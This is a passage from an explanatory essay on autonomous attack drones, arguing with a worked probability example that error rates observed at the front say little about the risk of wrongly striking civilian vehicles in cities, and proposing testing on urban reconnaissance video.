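Critics, including the Red Cross, object to letting software determine who or what is a legitimate target. Gerald Mako, writing in Small Wars Journal, adds that a drone without a data link may leave no operator log or video, which makes it hard to investigate an attack or establish who was responsible. This weakens the defenders' argument that problems are corrected quickly. Developers soon hear about drones that miss, because units complain, but they may never learn that a drone hit the wrong vehicle.

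The risk of a wrong attack depends heavily on how many civilians a drone encounters. Suppose a searching drone wrongly attacks one in every 500 civilian vehicles it encounters. If it encounters one such vehicle every ten flights at the front, 1,000 flights would produce an average of 0.2 wrong attacks, with an 82 per cent chance of none. Over a city, the same drone might encounter 300 civilian vehicles in one flight. If its errors were independent, the chance of a wrong attack on that flight would be 1 − 0.998³⁰⁰, or 45 per cent. A thousand flights at the front without a wrong attack would therefore not rule out this level of risk over a city.

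The target profile may not suit a city either. The ZIR software can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and artillery. This is useful where soldiers drive civilian vehicles to the front, but in a city a minivan is almost always in civilian use. CSIS also reports that dense urban surroundings often confuse sensors, software and trained operators.

Misses are also more dangerous. A drone that explodes 20 metres from a lorry may harm nobody in an empty field, but could kill people in a shop if the lorry is in a street. The Molniya in Zaporizhzhia killed three people without reaching its target.

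Results from the front would carry over to a city better for target lock than for independent search, because a person would still have looked at the object and its surroundings. But the operator would need a way to cancel after the lock, since a pedestrian can step into the street in 18 seconds, and buildings may block the radio link when the operator needs to cancel. For searching drones, a record from the front is nearly useless as evidence about a city. Developers could get better evidence fairly cheaply by running each new version on reconnaissance video of towns, before anyone at the front used it, and counting how often it would have attacked a civilian vehicle.
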